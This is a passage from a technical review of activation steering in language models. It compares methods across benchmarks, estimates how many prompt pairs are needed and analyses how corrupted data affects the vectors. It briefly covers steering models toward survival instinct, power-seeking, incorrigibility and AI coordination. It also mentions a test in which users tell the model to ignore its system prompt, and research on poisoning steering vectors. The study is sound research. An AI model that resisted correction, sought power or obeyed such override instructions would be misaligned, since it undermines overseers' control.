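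Their own objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops that comparison. For a target reply y⁺ and an ordinary reply y⁻, it computes

Δ⁺ = β · log P(y⁺ | x; v) / |y⁺| − log P(y⁻ | x; v) / |y⁻|

where |y| is the number of tokens in a reply. The weight β is at least 1 and grows with the unsteered model's preference for the ordinary reply. If the unsteered log-probabilities are −100 for the target and −40 for the ordinary reply, β is 60. A second term, Δ⁻, reverses the two replies and measures their probabilities after removing any positive component along v from the activations. Training maximises log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function. The vector should therefore produce the behaviour when added, and the model should lose the behaviour when its activations have no component along the vector.

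During training, Wu and colleagues also draw a random coefficient for each example, so the vector has to work at several strengths. They report that this made training much more stable.

*AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. Training adjusts the direction so that adding it to the model's activations makes the target replies more probable. The amount added during training depends on how strongly the text already activates the direction. At test time, the experimenter adds the direction like any other steering vector.

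### Im and Li's comparison on Llama 2

Im and Li first consider an idealised dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*:

h⁺ = h⁻ + v\*

The mean difference recovers v\* exactly. PCA of the differences gives no direction, because identical differences have no variance. PCA of the pooled activations returns the direction in which the questions vary most, which in the example is almost perpendicular to v\*. The classifier's vector points in a similar direction to v\* but is much too short.

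They then tested the four methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions for seven behaviours. All the vectors came from the residual stream at layer 13. For each vector, they chose a coefficient between 0.5 and 3 using validation questions, then measured the average probability of the intended answer on a separate test set. They repeated this with negative coefficients. The table gives these probabilities as percentages, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted, so a good method has a high first number and a low second one.

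| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69 / 14 | 47 / 24 | 47 / 35 | 42 / 21 |
| Corrigibility | 86 / 24 | 64 / 51 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 37 |
| One-boxing | 65 / 32 | 51 / 41 | 51 / 41 | 54 / 37 |
| Refusal | 88 / 23 | 64 / 63 | 65 / 64 | 79 / 49 |
| Self-awareness | 65 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 36 / 33 | 40 / 18 |
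| Survival instinct | 62 / 22 | 55 / 34 | 55 / 34 | 43 / 34 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 / 28 | 54 / 44 | 54 / 44 | 56 / 36 |

The mean difference did best on every behaviour in both directions. The average gap between adding and subtracting was 49 percentage points for the mean difference, 23 for the classifier, 11 for PCA of the differences and 8 for PCA of the activations.

Some of this advantage may come from length rather than direction. The coefficient could not exceed 3 for any method, even though the principal components had length 1 and the classifier vector was short. For corrigibility, Im and Li's plots show that the classifier and the mean difference pointed in similar directions, so a larger coefficient might have closed much of the performance gap. The same plots suggest that PCA failed more because of direction than length, since the positive and negative activations barely separated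 along its directions. A fairer test of direction would scale all the vectors to the same length and then tune the coefficient over a wide range.

Im and Li also tested steering in free text. They appended full answers to open questions, read the activation at the last token, and had GPT-4 score the steered replies. The mean difference produced the largest gap in scores between coefficients of +1 and −1 for four behaviours, and the classifier did for the other three. For corrigibility, the gap was 7.58 points with the classifier and 2.28 with the mean difference.

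Adding the mean-difference vector for refusal gave a refusal score of 10, and subtracting it gave 9.6, so the reported effect was the difference, +0.4. The two PCA vectors gave scores between 4.3 and 4.6 in both directions, which is probably close to the unsteered score. If so, subtracting the mean-difference vector also made the model refuse more, which the reported effect doesn't show.

The classifier vector also did better on multiple-choice questions where Llama already preferred the intended answer. Adding it raised that answer's probability by 1 to 12 points for all seven behaviours, whereas adding the mean difference lowered it. A smaller push from the classifier vector would explain part of this, so the advantage may come from moderate steering rather than from using a classifier.

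### *AxBench*

*AxBench* is much larger and compares the methods on free text. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most concepts are fairly concrete, such as terms related to apple trees. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. For each concept, *AxBench* tries 14 steering strengths on five instructions, keeps the best and tests it on five others. The steering score, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency.

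The benchmark also measures detection, or how well each direction can be used to recognise the concept in new text. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over the four model and layer combinations.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
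| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
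| Vector trained on target replies | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference but scored less than half as high on steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they classified the training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. These results are good evidence that detection and steering are different tasks.

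Detection may also have been too easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. A direction could therefore score well by responding to the vocabulary of the generated texts, even if the model doesn't use that information when it writes.

Small differences between steering scores mean little. When five people each rated 30 outputs, their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. The gap between ReFT-r1 and the mean difference is probably real, but the ranking of PCA and the probe could easily change.

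*AxBench* also tested the methods over different ranges of steering strength, because it multiplied each trial factor by the largest activation that the method produced on the detection data. It scaled every direction to length 1 except the trained vector, which it found hard to use for steering at that length. The trained vector's score of 0.026 may therefore reflect a poor choice of scale or training settings more than a bad objective.

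### Where later rankings disagree

Wu and colleagues' results support this explanation. They again used the language-modelling objective, trained one vector per concept on the same concepts and models, and got far higher scores. The mean-difference scores below are the original ones from *AxBench*.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
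| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Vector trained by language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Earlier trained vector in *AxBench* | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

At layer 20 of the larger model, the language-modelling vector scored 0.788, compared with 0.024 in *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues had added the random coefficients and searched 72 combinations of settings for each method and objective, so the training recipe seems to have mattered a lot. Switching from language modelling to RePS helped much less. On Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the two objectives scored within 0.05 of each other, and both scored well below prompting (on the 12-billion-parameter model, RePS scored 1.230 and prompting 1.486).

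The mean difference didn't get a similar search, though it has few settings to tune. The best of the trained vectors score two to four times as high, and better tuning alone probably wouldn't close that gap.

How well autoencoder features steer also depends on how they are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. They looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag and mostly inactive in others, then removed those that seemed unlikely to affect the output. On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA reference in *AxBench*, which scored around 0.6, but worse than prompting.

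Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature. They say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing one for each concept. When they tested 100 random features with their usual labels, the scores were close to the original scores, so the improvement probably comes mainly from the choice of features and labels. The new concepts are also simpler, since they are popular tags such as "baseball", and prompting did better on them too. We can't tell whether the autoencoder features would beat a mean difference, because none was computed from the same posts.

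In the most recent comparison, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. Their data are better matched than those in *AxBench* because, in each of the 72 pairs per concept, one language model wrote both replies to the same instruction. The figures below are for the 2-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts. Each column shows the change from the unsteered model in a score that runs from 0 to 2.

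| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Vector trained by language modelling | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The trained vector, which ranked last in *AxBench*, had more than twice the concept gain of the mean difference here, but it also reduced relevance and fluency more. Yang and colleagues left out methods whose overall score rose by less than 0.1, including the probe, both PCA methods and the autoencoder features. The mean difference therefore ranks above these simpler methods, as it did in *AxBench*, despite the different training data.

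Yang and colleagues also use one strength per method for these figures, while *AxBench* chooses one per concept. Using a single strength lowers the scores of methods whose best strength varies a lot between concepts, which is another reason not to compare scores across the two benchmarks.

Prompting looks even stronger when Yang and colleagues include side effects on knowledge, reasoning, safety and bias. No activation method produced more of the concept than prompting without also having a larger average side effect. One method that adjusts a learned direction's strength at each token raised the concept score by 1.30 on the larger model, but it worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. To check whether this conclusion depended on weighting all eleven measures equally, they drew a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in over 99.8%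 of them, and in about 90% when the weights were concentrated on a few measures.

These tests suit prompting, since the concepts are easy to put into words and chat models learn to follow instructions. In another test, Wu and colleagues tried to suppress 20 behaviours while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275, while subtracting a RePS vector scored 0.734. The user can override an instruction in the prompt with another instruction, but has no direct access to the vector.

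Im and Li's finding that the mean difference is best therefore holds mainly among methods that don't train on the model's output. The mean difference also beat PCA and probes in *AxBench*, but well-trained vectors clearly beat it on free text. It is a sensible first choice because it takes one run of the model per text and has almost nothing to tune. Training a vector is worth the effort when the mean difference steers too weakly and the experimenter has enough validation prompts to choose the settings.

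### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | Compute | Main weakness | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Examples of both sides, preferably with the same prompts | One run of the model per text | Keeps every systematic difference between the sides | Best on all seven multiple-choice sets in Im and Li |
| PCA of differences | Matched pairs | One run per text and a quick calculation | Can return a nuisance that varies more than the behaviour | Average gap of 11 points in Im and Li, against 49 for the mean difference |
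| PCA of pooled activations | Texts with and without the behaviour; labels only for the sign | One run per text and a quick calculation | Usually follows topic or format | Average gap of 8 points in Im and Li |
| Mean-centring | Target texts and a general corpus | One run per text | Keeps whatever else sets the target texts apart | Indirect: a similar design scored 0.239 in *AxBench* |
| Logistic regression | Labelled examples, not necessarily paired | One run per text and brief training on the stored activations | Finds what separates the sides, which may not be what steers | Best on three of seven free-text sets in Im and Li, but 0.098 in *AxBench* |
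| Linear discriminant analysis | Labelled examples, more than the number of dimensions unless regularised | One run per text and the inversion of a large matrix | Gives little weight to noisy directions that the model may use | None of these benchmarks tests it for steering |
| Autoencoder feature | A trained autoencoder and a way to choose the feature | High to train, low if one already exists | A suitable feature may be missing or badly labelled | Close to LoRA on several forums in Jørgensen and Hansen |
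| Vector trained on a dataset | Prompts with target replies, plus ordinary replies for preference objectives | Many training steps through the model, plus a search over settings | Very sensitive to the training recipe | Scores of 0.61 to 0.89 with RePS on Gemma 2 in Wu and colleagues |

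## How many prompt pairs are enough

An experimenter can stop collecting pairs when adding more no longer changes the vector's direction, or when it no longer improves steering. These two criteria can lead to very different numbers of pairs. The direction may keep changing in ways that don't affect the output, and it may stop changing while the vector still steers badly.

### When the direction stops moving

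Braun tested convergence on 36 behaviour datasets, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions with the answer appended. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of those pairs at each size from 15 to 150. Braun computed a vector from each subset and measured its cosine similarity with the reference. For most datasets, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

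Behaviours that were easy to steer generally converged faster. The noise model predicts this if the activation differences for those behaviours agree more, and the earlier length ratios roughly indicate how much more. In the easiest datasets, a single activation difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, which corresponds to a noise ratio r of about 3. In the hardest, it was more than four times as long, so r was above 15. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true mean would then take about 28 pairs for the easiest behaviours and at least about 140 for the hardest.

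A vector that converges quickly does not always steer well. In an appendix table, the behaviour ranked 32nd of 36 for steerability has an average cosine of 0.90 with the reference, the same as the behaviour ranked first.

### Subsets that belong to the reference

This design has a weakness, because each subset is part of the reference it is compared with. Any error in the subset's average also appears, diluted, in the reference, so the two vectors agree partly because they share errors. Suppose that the subset has n pairs and the reference has N. The dot product of their errors averages σ²/N instead of zero, and the measured cosine becomes

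(1 + r/N) / √((1 + r/n)(1 + r/N)) = √((1 + r/N) / (1 + r/n))

For r = 100, n = 100 and N = 500, this gives √(1.2/2), or 0.77. The subset's cosine with the true mean is only 1/√2, or 0.71. The error is smaller for cleaner data and larger for noisier data:

| Noise ratio (r) | True cosine, 100 pairs | Measured against 500 pairs that include them | Two disjoint sets of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
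| 30 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| No common direction | undefined | 0.45 | 0 |

The main danger, shown in the last row, is that the cosine between a subset's average and the average of all 500 activation differences would climb to 1 as the subset grew to the full set, even if the differences had nothing in common. With 100 differences, it would already be about 0.45.

For most of Braun's datasets, the correction is small. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.93 with the true mean, and 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87. So 150 pairs still give a fairly stable direction, but directions from the datasets that converge slowest are probably less stable than they appear from their curves.

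The remedy is to split the pairs into two halves that share no examples, compute a vector from each, and compare the two vectors. If each half has n pairs, their cosine is about 1/(1 + r/n), and it stays near zero when there is no common direction. This figure understates the quality of the final vector, which uses all the pairs. If s is the cosine between the halves, the cosine between the full vector and the true mean is about

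√(2s / (1 + s))

Halves that agree at 0.5 therefore imply about 0.82 for the full vector, and halves that agree at 0.8 imply about 0.94.

Scores from a sample can agree more closely with scores from a larger set that contains it than with scores from a separate sample of the same size. *SteerQuant* (2026), a paper on storing neural networks at lower numerical precision, provides an example from a neighbouring field. It scores 10,360 regions using 320 observations. Scores from 160 of those observations had a median rank correlation of 0.993 with scores from all 320, while the median between two disjoint sets of 160 was 0.967.

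The gap is much wider in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which learns a direction that predicts people's preferences between replies. Directions fitted to different splits of the data from the same 941 users had an average cosine similarity of about 0.86, compared with 0.37 for directions fitted to two halves with no users in common. Part of the drop comes from having fewer users in each half, but under the noise model, directions fitted to two separate groups of 941 users would still have a cosine similarity of only about 0.54.

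Yet the direction from one half predicted the other half's held-out preferences almost as well as that half's own direction did, with an accuracy of 0.670 compared with 0.672. These were reward directions rather than steering vectors, but the result shows that a low split-half cosine doesn't by itself mean that a vector needs more data.

### Ten pairs with a repeated instruction

In Braun's experiments, vectors converged fastest when the prompts put an instruction before the question and did not append an answer. With 10 pairs, these vectors had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most datasets. When the prompts also appended an answer, Braun reports cosines above 0.8. By the formula for overlapping sets, a cosine above 0.95 with 10 pairs implies a noise ratio of about 1 or less.

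Braun attributes this to stronger elicitation. A chat model follows instructions, so telling it to be myopic or patient should activate the behaviour more strongly and consistently than a bare question does. The true mean vector would then be longer relative to the noise, so fewer pairs would be enough.

A less favourable explanation is that Braun used the same two instructions, one encouraging and one discouraging, in every pair of a dataset. For wealth-seeking, one instruction describes someone who prioritises accumulating wealth, and the other describes someone focused on altruism, ethics and the greater good. Every activation difference therefore contains the difference between these two passages, including the contrast with altruism. This shared bias makes the differences agree with one another even if they don't match the direction of the behaviour.

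The instruction can make the steering vector more repeatable but less accurate. Suppose that r is 10 without the instruction, and that the instruction adds the same vector to every difference. This added vector is perpendicular to the true mean m and three times as long. The squared length of the average then rises from ‖m‖² to 10‖m‖², so the measured noise ratio falls from 10 to 1. The average of ten pairs now has a cosine of about 0.95 with the vector it converges to. But that limit has a cosine of only 0.32 with m, while ten pairs without the instruction would have reached 0.71.

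The answer token probably contributes too. In Braun's appendix table, which doesn't state the subset size, the behaviour ranked 34th had an average cosine of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.65 when prompts had an appended answer but no instruction. Noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would not produce such a wide range. Vectors from some subsets must have pointed almost opposite to the reference vector, so much of the error lay along one or a few directions. The difference between "Yes" and "No", or between A and B, is an obvious candidate, because a small random subset rarely contains equal numbers of each. Prompts without an appended answer avoid this imbalance. For the same behaviour, the average cosine was 0.99 with an instruction alone and 0.68 with an instruction and an appended answer.

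In Braun's steering tests, no prompt type was consistently best, which gives some reason to doubt that stronger elicitation is the whole explanation. If the instructions had mainly made the behaviour's direction clearer, vectors built from prompts with instructions would probably have steered better. However, all the test questions used the plain format, which may favour vectors built from that format, so the results are not decisive.

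A better test would use many wordings of the instruction, with no wording appearing in both halves. If the halves still agreed after 10 pairs, that would support stronger elicitation as the explanation, at least for features that the wordings don't share. If the agreement fell sharply, most of it must have come from the repeated text.

### When steering stops improving

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) varied the number of prompt pairs and measured the change in the percentage of test questions on which the model gave the answer showing the target trait. They used the Llama 3 Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from the same Anthropic collection that Braun used. The targets included the Big Five personality traits, honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking.

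Hao and colleagues found that vectors built from 160 pairs, a fifth of the training questions, performed almost identically to vectors built from the full set. They then tried smaller sets whose sizes followed the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). They report diminishing returns at around 80 samples in the abstract and convergence at around 100 in the text. The nearest Fibonacci numbers are 55, 89 and 144, so the experiment could hardly distinguish 80 from 100.

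The plateau is in the average over all the traits, so some traits may have needed more pairs. The measure also has a ceiling. As Hao and colleagues point out, a model that already gives the honest answer 95% of the time can improve by only 5 percentage points, however good the vector is.

They also measured damage to general knowledge with MMLU. The table shows the average percentage change in the score from the unsteered model:

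| Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 13 | +3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Most of the damage disappears within the first five pairs. This fits the noise model, in which the stray part of the push shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Hao and colleagues multiply the mean difference by the coefficient without normalizing it, so the longer vector from a single pair also pushes harder. Some of the damage from a single pair may therefore come from the stronger push, and a lower coefficient would have reduced that damage.

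*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of longer answers, points to a similar range. It uses steering vectors to produce varied solutions while training a model by reinforcement learning. To build a vector for expert-level explanation, the researchers sampled correct solutions from the target model, for example Qwen3-4B, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one once for an expert and once for a beginner. A language model judged the style of the steered solutions on a scale from 0 (elementary) to 100 (expert).

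The expertise score rose quickly with the first pairs and then levelled off. According to the plot's caption, saturation starts after 100 to 150 pairs, but according to the text, it starts after 20 to 50. The lower range may describe where most of the gain had occurred, and the higher range where the curve became nearly flat. Zhang and colleagues used 200 pairs per behaviour in their main experiments, which is enough by either estimate.

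Their pairs were also unusually clean. Both rewrites had to reach the correct answer, and for expertise, the expert version had to score at least 70 and the beginner version at most 30. Filtered pairs should have a lower noise ratio than unfiltered ones, so someone who skips the filter may need more pairs.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, cited earlier), varied both the steering coefficient and the dataset size. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. Larger datasets tolerated higher coefficients. The text doesn't give the sample sizes, so readers can't use the result to decide how many prompt pairs to collect.

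Comparing dataset sizes at one fixed coefficient can be misleading. The sizes can look equivalent at a low coefficient because even the noisy vector from a small dataset does little harm. A high coefficient can make the small dataset look useless when its vector would have worked at a lower one. A fair comparison requires choosing the coefficient separately for each size.

### Why the counts are not interchangeable

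| Study | Model | Source of the contrast | Measure | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Llama 2 7B Chat | Appended answers to multiple-choice questions | Cosine with a 500-pair vector | Above 0.95 at 150 pairs for most datasets |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct | Appended answers to multiple-choice questions | Share of answers showing the trait | About 80 to 100 pairs |
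| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, given as an example | Filtered expert and beginner rewrites | Judge's score for expertise | 20 to 50 or 100 to 150 pairs |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Contrasting prompts on shared questions | Judge's score for the trait, by coefficient | No count given |

The last column mixes different quantities. A cosine of 0.95 describes the vector, while a plateau in the model's answers also depends on the coefficient, the test questions and the sensitivity of the measure. With r = 10, going from 50 pairs to 1,000 raises the cosine with the true mean from about 0.91 to 0.995. If both vectors have the same length, the larger dataset increases the component along the true mean by only about 9%. A slightly higher coefficient on the 50-pair vector would make up the difference, and a noisy judge might not detect it. The model's behaviour can therefore plateau at 50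 or 100 pairs while the vector's direction is still changing.

Studies also differ in what they count as a pair. Bas and Novak describe combining each of 5 positive and 5 negative prompts with 20 questions, which gives 200 examples per behaviour, or 100 pairs. Braun's 100 pairs instead contain 100 different questions, all in one format.

A plateau also applies only to the kind of question tested. Hao and colleagues tried their vectors on 540 new questions that the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote to resemble ordinary chatbot requests. They found no obvious steering effect, even with vectors that worked on the original format. More pairs in the original format would make such a vector more precise, but this is unlikely to help much if the format is the problem.

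### A procedure for choosing the number

Because the noise ratio varies so much between behaviours, estimating it is better than copying a number from another study. A pilot of 20 pairs is a reasonable start. The questions should be independent of one another and use the same format as the final dataset. If the pairs end in answer letters, the experimenter can run each question with the options in both orders and average the two activation differences, which largely cancels the letter effect.

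Twenty activation differences give 190 pairwise cosine similarities, and their average gives an estimate of r, as shown earlier. An average of 0.09, for example, gives r = 10.1. The experimenter then chooses a target cosine c with the true mean. Setting c = 1/√(1 + r/n) and solving for n gives

n = r · c² / (1 − c²)

For r = 10.1 and c = 0.95, this is 10.1 × 0.9025/0.0975, or about 94 pairs. Other values give:

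| Noise ratio (r) | c = 0.90 | c = 0.95 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 13 | 28 | 148 |
| 10.1 | 44 | 94 | 498 |
| 30 | 128 | 278 | 1,478 |
| 100 | 427 | 926 | 4,926 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than five times as many pairs. That is rarely worthwhile for steering, but it may be for studying the direction itself.

When the average cosine is small, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. If the pilot had given 0.06 instead of 0.09, r would be 15.7 and the target would rise from 94 pairs to 145. Leaving out each pair in turn and recalculating shows whether one or two unusual questions determine the result. An average of 0.01 implies more than 900 pairs, and a value at or below zero gives no usable estimate. In either case, rewriting the pairs makes more sense than collecting hundreds more of the same kind.

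After collecting the n pairs, the experimenter should check the forecast by randomly splitting them in half many times and averaging the cosine between the two halves' vectors. With 94 pairs and r = 10.1, the average should be about 0.82, which corresponds to 0.95 for the full vector. A much lower average means the pilot estimate of the noise was too low. Near-copies of a question must stay in the same half, or the halves will share errors, and each half should contain equal numbers of each answer letter.

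Comparing random halves of the dataset can't reveal a bias that all the pairs share. If the dataset has several formats, another split can put different formats in each half. Suppose random halves agree at 0.82, but halves from two different formats agree at only 0.45. The earlier model would give these values if each format's bias were as large as the true mean. Adding another format would then help more than adding pairs to the existing ones.

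The last check measures the vectors' effect on behaviour. The experimenter computes vectors from about a quarter, half and all of the pairs, here 23, 47 and 94, using several random subsets for each of the smaller sizes. The experimenter then chooses a coefficient for each vector on validation questions and compares the vectors on test questions. The comparison should include the average effect, the share of anti-steerable examples and the quality of the text. It is also useful to measure stability on one set of examples and steering on another, as *The Geometric Canary* (2026) does, so that shared examples can't create a link between the two.

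If the full set does no better than the half-sized subsets, allowing for variation among the subsets, there is little reason to collect more pairs of the same kind. If performance is still rising, the experimenter can double the dataset and repeat the check. If the halves agree but steering is still poor, the number of pairs is probably not the problem. Braun's vectors used 250 pairs, enough for a stable direction in most datasets, but they still had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions.

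## Wrong and misleading examples in the data

Collecting more pairs doesn't help if a fixed share of them is wrong. Swapping the labels on 10% of pairs shifts the expected average by the same amount in a dataset of 100 pairs as in one of 10,000. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how much bad data a steering vector can tolerate by corrupting up to 40% of the data. The vectors mostly kept working with up to 10 to 20% bad data, but more than that could do marked harm.

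### The corruption experiments

The experiments used three open chat models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). The six behaviours were coordination with other AIs, myopic reward, power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and incorrigibility. Anderson and colleagues chose incorrigibility over corrigibility because the unsteered models were already so corrigible that steering could add little. For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs to build the vector and 200 to test it. They ran each setting three times, corrupting a different random selection of pairs each time.

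The main score was the average logit difference on the test questions. They also compared each corrupted vector with a clean vector built from the good pairs alone, measuring the cosine similarity between the two and the corrupted vector's projection onto the clean one.

Anderson and colleagues tuned the coefficient on the clean vector and kept it for all the corrupted ones, so a vector that had only become shorter scored worse, even if a higher coefficient would have fixed it. They also picked behaviours that steer well, so the tolerance of 10 to 20% may be too high for behaviours with noisier activation differences.

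In a preliminary test, Anderson and colleagues added artificial activations, which made up 30% of the data, to turn the vector by a chosen angle in a random direction. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied a lot between runs, and moderate turns often did little harm. For some behaviours, a turned vector did better on average. They conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean vector, which would explain why some bad data is harmless.

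### Random text

The mildest corruption replaced pairs with random characters, about as long as the original texts. In most cases this had little effect on steering. The vector's direction hardly changed, but it became shorter.

Random strings shrink the vector in proportion to the fraction of pairs they replace. Suppose they have the same average activation g on both sides of the contrast. If they replace a fraction p of the pairs, the two averages become (1 − p)a⁺ + pg and (1 − p)a⁻ + pg, where a⁺ and a⁻ are the clean averages. Their difference is (1 − p)m, where m is the true mean difference. With 30% random text, the vector keeps 70% of its length, and multiplying the coefficient by 1.43 compensates.

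### Swapped labels

Swapping the labels of a pair reverses its activation difference. If this happens to a random fraction p of the pairs, the expected average is

(1 − p)m + p(−m) = (1 − 2p)m

The vector keeps its direction while p is below 0.5, but its expected length falls to 0.6 of the original at p = 0.2 and to 0.2 at p = 0.4. The expected length reaches zero at p = 0.5, and above that the vector points in the opposite direction.

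The sampling errors don't shrink along with the mean, because a reversed error is as long as the original. The noise ratio r therefore rises to

r′ = (r + 4p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)²

where 4p(1 − p) is the extra variance from mixing m with −m. For r = 10, this gives about 30 at p = 0.2 and 274 at p = 0.4. With 800 pairs, the earlier formula then gives cosines of 0.98 and 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.99 for clean data. These figures are slightly pessimistic, since the extra variance lies along m and doesn't turn the vector.

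The experiments fit this calculation well. Swapped labels barely changed the angle but shortened the vector far more than random text did. For most behaviours, steering became clearly worse once more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

Retuning the coefficient can repair much of this damage. Multiplying it by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.7 at p = 0.2 and 5 at p = 0.4, restores the intended push. The usual search on validation questions will find the higher coefficient without knowing p, if its range extends that far. But the higher coefficient also amplifies the stray part of the vector. With r = 10 and 800 pairs, the stray part is 0.11 times as long as m in clean data and 0.56 times as long after retuning at p = 0.4. With only 100 pairs, it would be 1.6 times as long after the same retuning. So retuning works when there are plenty of pairs and well under half the labels are wrong.

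It also requires the errors to be random. Suppose half the pairs are about money, with the difference (1, 1), and half are about food, with the difference (1, −1). The clean average is (1, 0). Swapping a random 20% of the pairs gives about (0.6, 0), which has the right direction. If the swapped pairs are all about money, the average is (0.6, −0.4). Its cosine with the clean vector is 0.83, and changing the coefficient can't correct the direction.

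Wrong labels in the test set cause a different problem by making steerable questions look anti-steerable. If a vector works on 90% of the questions and 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of whether the vector works, then 26% of the questions (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) will look anti-steerable rather than 10%.

### Examples of another behaviour

Pairs that belong to a different behaviour do more harm. If q is the mean difference for the other behaviour, replacing a fraction p of the pairs gives the vector

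(1 − p)m + pq

Swapped labels are the special case q = −m. If q points neither along m nor directly opposite to it, the vector changes direction and includes part of the second behaviour.

The table shows the results for p = 0.3, assuming that m and q both have length 1. Anderson and colleagues measured the cosine similarities between behaviours in Llama, but the other figures are illustrative.

| Intended behaviour | Behaviour mixed in | Cosine between them | Push along the intended behaviour | Cosine with the clean vector | Push along the other behaviour, clean → corrupted |
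|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | Incorrigibility | −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.67 → −0.17 |
| Myopic reward | Power-seeking | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.91 | −0.12 → 0.22 |
| Coordination with other AIs | Power-seeking | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

A clean coordination vector also pushes strongly against incorrigibility. The mixing removes most of that push and half of the intended one. For myopic reward, raising the coefficient by 50% would restore the intended push to 1 but also increase the push towards power-seeking to 0.33.

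The measured effects were similar. When the two behaviours pointed in roughly opposite directions, the intended effect fell and the score for the other behaviour rose. When they pointed in similar directions, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and the intended effect sometimes improved. Mistral and OLMo mostly gave the same results as Llama, but in a few cases the other behaviour's score didn't rise.

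An experimenter who checks only the intended behaviour may not notice that this kind of corruption has given the vector a second one, because the intended effect hardly changes at low levels of corruption. Scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge also changed little. The 10 to 20% tolerance does not cover deliberate tampering. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) found that much smaller, specially designed changes can compromise a vector while its intended effect looks normal.

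### Correct labels that still mislead

Correctly labeled data can also be misleading if one topic is overrepresented. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on ten *AxBench* concepts with two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of five topic groups, while the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. With the skewed data, the steering score of a method based on plain averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic.

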